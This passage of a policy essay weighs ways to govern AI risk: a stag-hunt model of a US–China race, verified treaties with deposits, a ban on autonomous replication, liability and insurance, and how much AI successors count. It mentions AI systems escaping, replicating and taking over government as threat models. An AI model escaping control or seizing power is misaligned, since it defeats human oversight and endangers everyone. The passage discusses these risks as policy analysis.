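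Agreements between countries can provide more time, and Carlsmith argues that they may be easier to reach than people assume. In his example, if your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction and a 50 percent chance of a world order that your country leads. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 percent, and the resulting order is somewhere between one your country leads and one your rival leads.

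If an order led by your country is worth 1 to you, extinction 0 and an order led by your rival v, then rushing is worth 0.5 whatever your rival does. If your rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4v, so rushing is better. If your rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, which is more than 0.5 as long as v is above about 0.11. Each country therefore does best by doing what the other does, unless it thinks life under its rival is barely better than extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever its rival does.

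Countries would still need a way to trust each other. Assadi discusses a proposal by the political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries should deposit money in advance and lose it if they cheat. If cheating is worth $50 billion and inspectors catch 60 percent of cheats, the deposit has to be more than about $83 billion to deter cheating. The inspectors' tools also must not be rigged. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked harmless but secretly approved fakes. The winning program let an object with a tiny amount of nuclear material pass as a warhead.

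Kokotajlo's group has proposed Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regulatory regime with China as the plan's linchpin. A smaller agreement, such as one to report AI systems that escape, would test whether the two countries can verify anything about each other's AI. Success would weaken the decentralist claim that partial limits must grow into a world government. Repeated cheating, or inspectors needing access to more and more kinds of computer, would support that claim.

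A ban on autonomous replication alone requires less of governments than Plan A, because most companies and states have little to gain from copies they don't control. Its success depends mainly on whether enforcers can remove escaped copies faster than they replicate. Researchers could test this by releasing a harmless program that copies itself among volunteers' machines, with a built-in expiry date, and measuring how long defenders take to remove it.

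### Which failures people can undo

People who fear lasting tyranny and people who fear a permanent AI lineage both want to avoid mistakes that nobody can correct, but they disagree about which kind is harder to correct. Emergency powers have a mixed record of ending. American presidents still renew every year an emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Britain ended wartime food rationing, but not until 1954, nine years after the war.

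A worldwide limit could also make its own drawbacks hard to see. One commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that people know what they lose by blocking a technology mainly because other regions went ahead with it. A global pause would leave no such region for comparison. Fixed expiry dates could help, since supporters would have to argue for the limit again. Small exceptions could also help by letting people see what the limit prevents.

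Competition could also produce a failure that is hard to undo. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if all AI systems grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth itself speeds up, a small lead widens. Suppose one developer starts 10 percent ahead and each developer's growth rate is proportional to its own capability. By the time the follower's capability has grown tenfold, the leader is eleven times as capable as the follower. A shrinking gap between the best models would support the decentralists, while a gap that widened with each new model would suggest that competition was about to end on its own.

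Buterin therefore criticizes laboratories that hope to win the race and then act on everyone's behalf. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, from December 2026, reports his objection to "Plan C", in which safety-minded laboratories gain a lead, press for a worldwide halt and later share the benefits. If several laboratories follow this plan, they will race one another. He suggests storing parts of a model's parameters in different countries so that no single organization controls them all. This would make misuse harder but let any holder block the model. If each of five countries had a 5 percent chance of withholding its part in a given year, the chance that the model would be interrupted that year would be 23 percent.

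In a January 2025 essay, Buterin also wrote that if weaker rules failed, he would consider a pause that cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that needed weekly approval from three international bodies. These bodies could only approve all the machines or none, so officials could not exempt their friends. His proposal shows that a decentralist can support a strong limit if it is temporary and gives nobody an advantage.

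### Liability and mandatory insurance

Some people would let AI companies compete but make them pay for the harm they cause. A developer that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to prevent those that would cost more in damages than in prevention. Courts can hold developers liable without deciding which models may exist, so this approach fits Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge. Liability suits the attack on Hugging Face well because there was a known victim and a company that could afford to pay.

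A company's incentive to prevent harm weakens when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose an AI system has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Society should be willing to spend up to $1 billion to remove that risk. But a company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so its owners have reason to spend only up to $50 million. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgement-proof problem in 1986.

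Mandatory insurance can help, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. The Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting the boilers it insured in 1866. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, whereas there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. Insurers also can't cover unlimited losses. American nuclear operators must insure each site for $500 million and share further losses up to a total of about $16 billion. The Japanese government estimates the cost of the Fukushima disaster at roughly ten times that total.

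A larger difficulty is that liability can't deter an irreversible disaster. If everyone is dead, nobody can sue, and if AI systems have taken over the government, no court can enforce a judgement against them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for such risks in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that they took them. The extra payment for each warning accident would be

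D = (P_disaster/P_warning) × H,

where H is the harm from the disaster. If warning accidents are 100 times as likely as a $1 trillion disaster, a company would pay an extra $10 billion for each one. For human extinction, valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each, it would have to pay $800 trillion, which is more than all the private wealth in the world. The proposal therefore works for large disasters that come with frequent warnings, but it can't fully price extinction, and it does nothing if the disaster comes first.

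Liability also works only if there is someone to sue. An agent that owns itself and pays for its own servers has no employer, though a court could pursue whoever released it. In his 2025 essay, Buterin suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would punish victims of hacking, but it would give every company with a data centre a reason to improve its security.

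| Proposal | What has to be true for it to work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and mandatory insurance | Warnings come before disasters, and someone can pay | Irreversible disasters, and gradual losses with no victim who can sue |
| Ban on autonomous replication only | Enforcers remove copies faster than the copies multiply | Competition between companies |
| Defensive technology | Defence keeps pace with attack, and someone funds it | Attacks that nobody can block, and losses to peaceful competitors |

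The gaps in these proposals overlap only partly, so the proposals work better together. Liability would give companies a reason to buy defensive technology, and better defences would make a replication ban easier to enforce. None of the proposals addresses the gradual erosion of values through ordinary commerce, so someone who thinks that kind of selection is strong will want further measures.

### How much successors count

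Advocates of limits usually treat human extinction and the loss of present values as disasters even if AI successors do well. Hanson and Verdon give successors much more weight, while many liberal decentralists don't base their case on successors at all. Carlsmith's example shows how much the value placed on successors can matter. Suppose an order led by your own country is worth 1, an order led by your rival is worth 0.5, and an AI civilization without people is worth w. If your rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.675 + 0.1w to you and rushing is worth 0.5 + 0.5w, so holding back is better only if w is below about 0.44.

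Two people who agree on every probability in the example can therefore choose opposite policies. Someone who rates the AI civilization at 0.2 should hold back, and someone who rates it at 0.6 should rush, even against a patient rival. Evidence that AI systems can't feel anything should lower this rating, w, for people who care about experience, and evidence that they can would raise it, except for people who think only human lives count.

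Preserving present values is a separate concern from human survival, because people could survive in a world that had lost most of what they now care about. Studies of how values have changed over past centuries could test Hanson's expectation that they will change beyond recognition anyway, but can't establish how much to regret the change. To find out whether two people disagree about probabilities or about values, a researcher could give them the same hypothetical probabilities and ask them to choose again. If they still choose differently, more research on AI replication won't resolve their disagreement.
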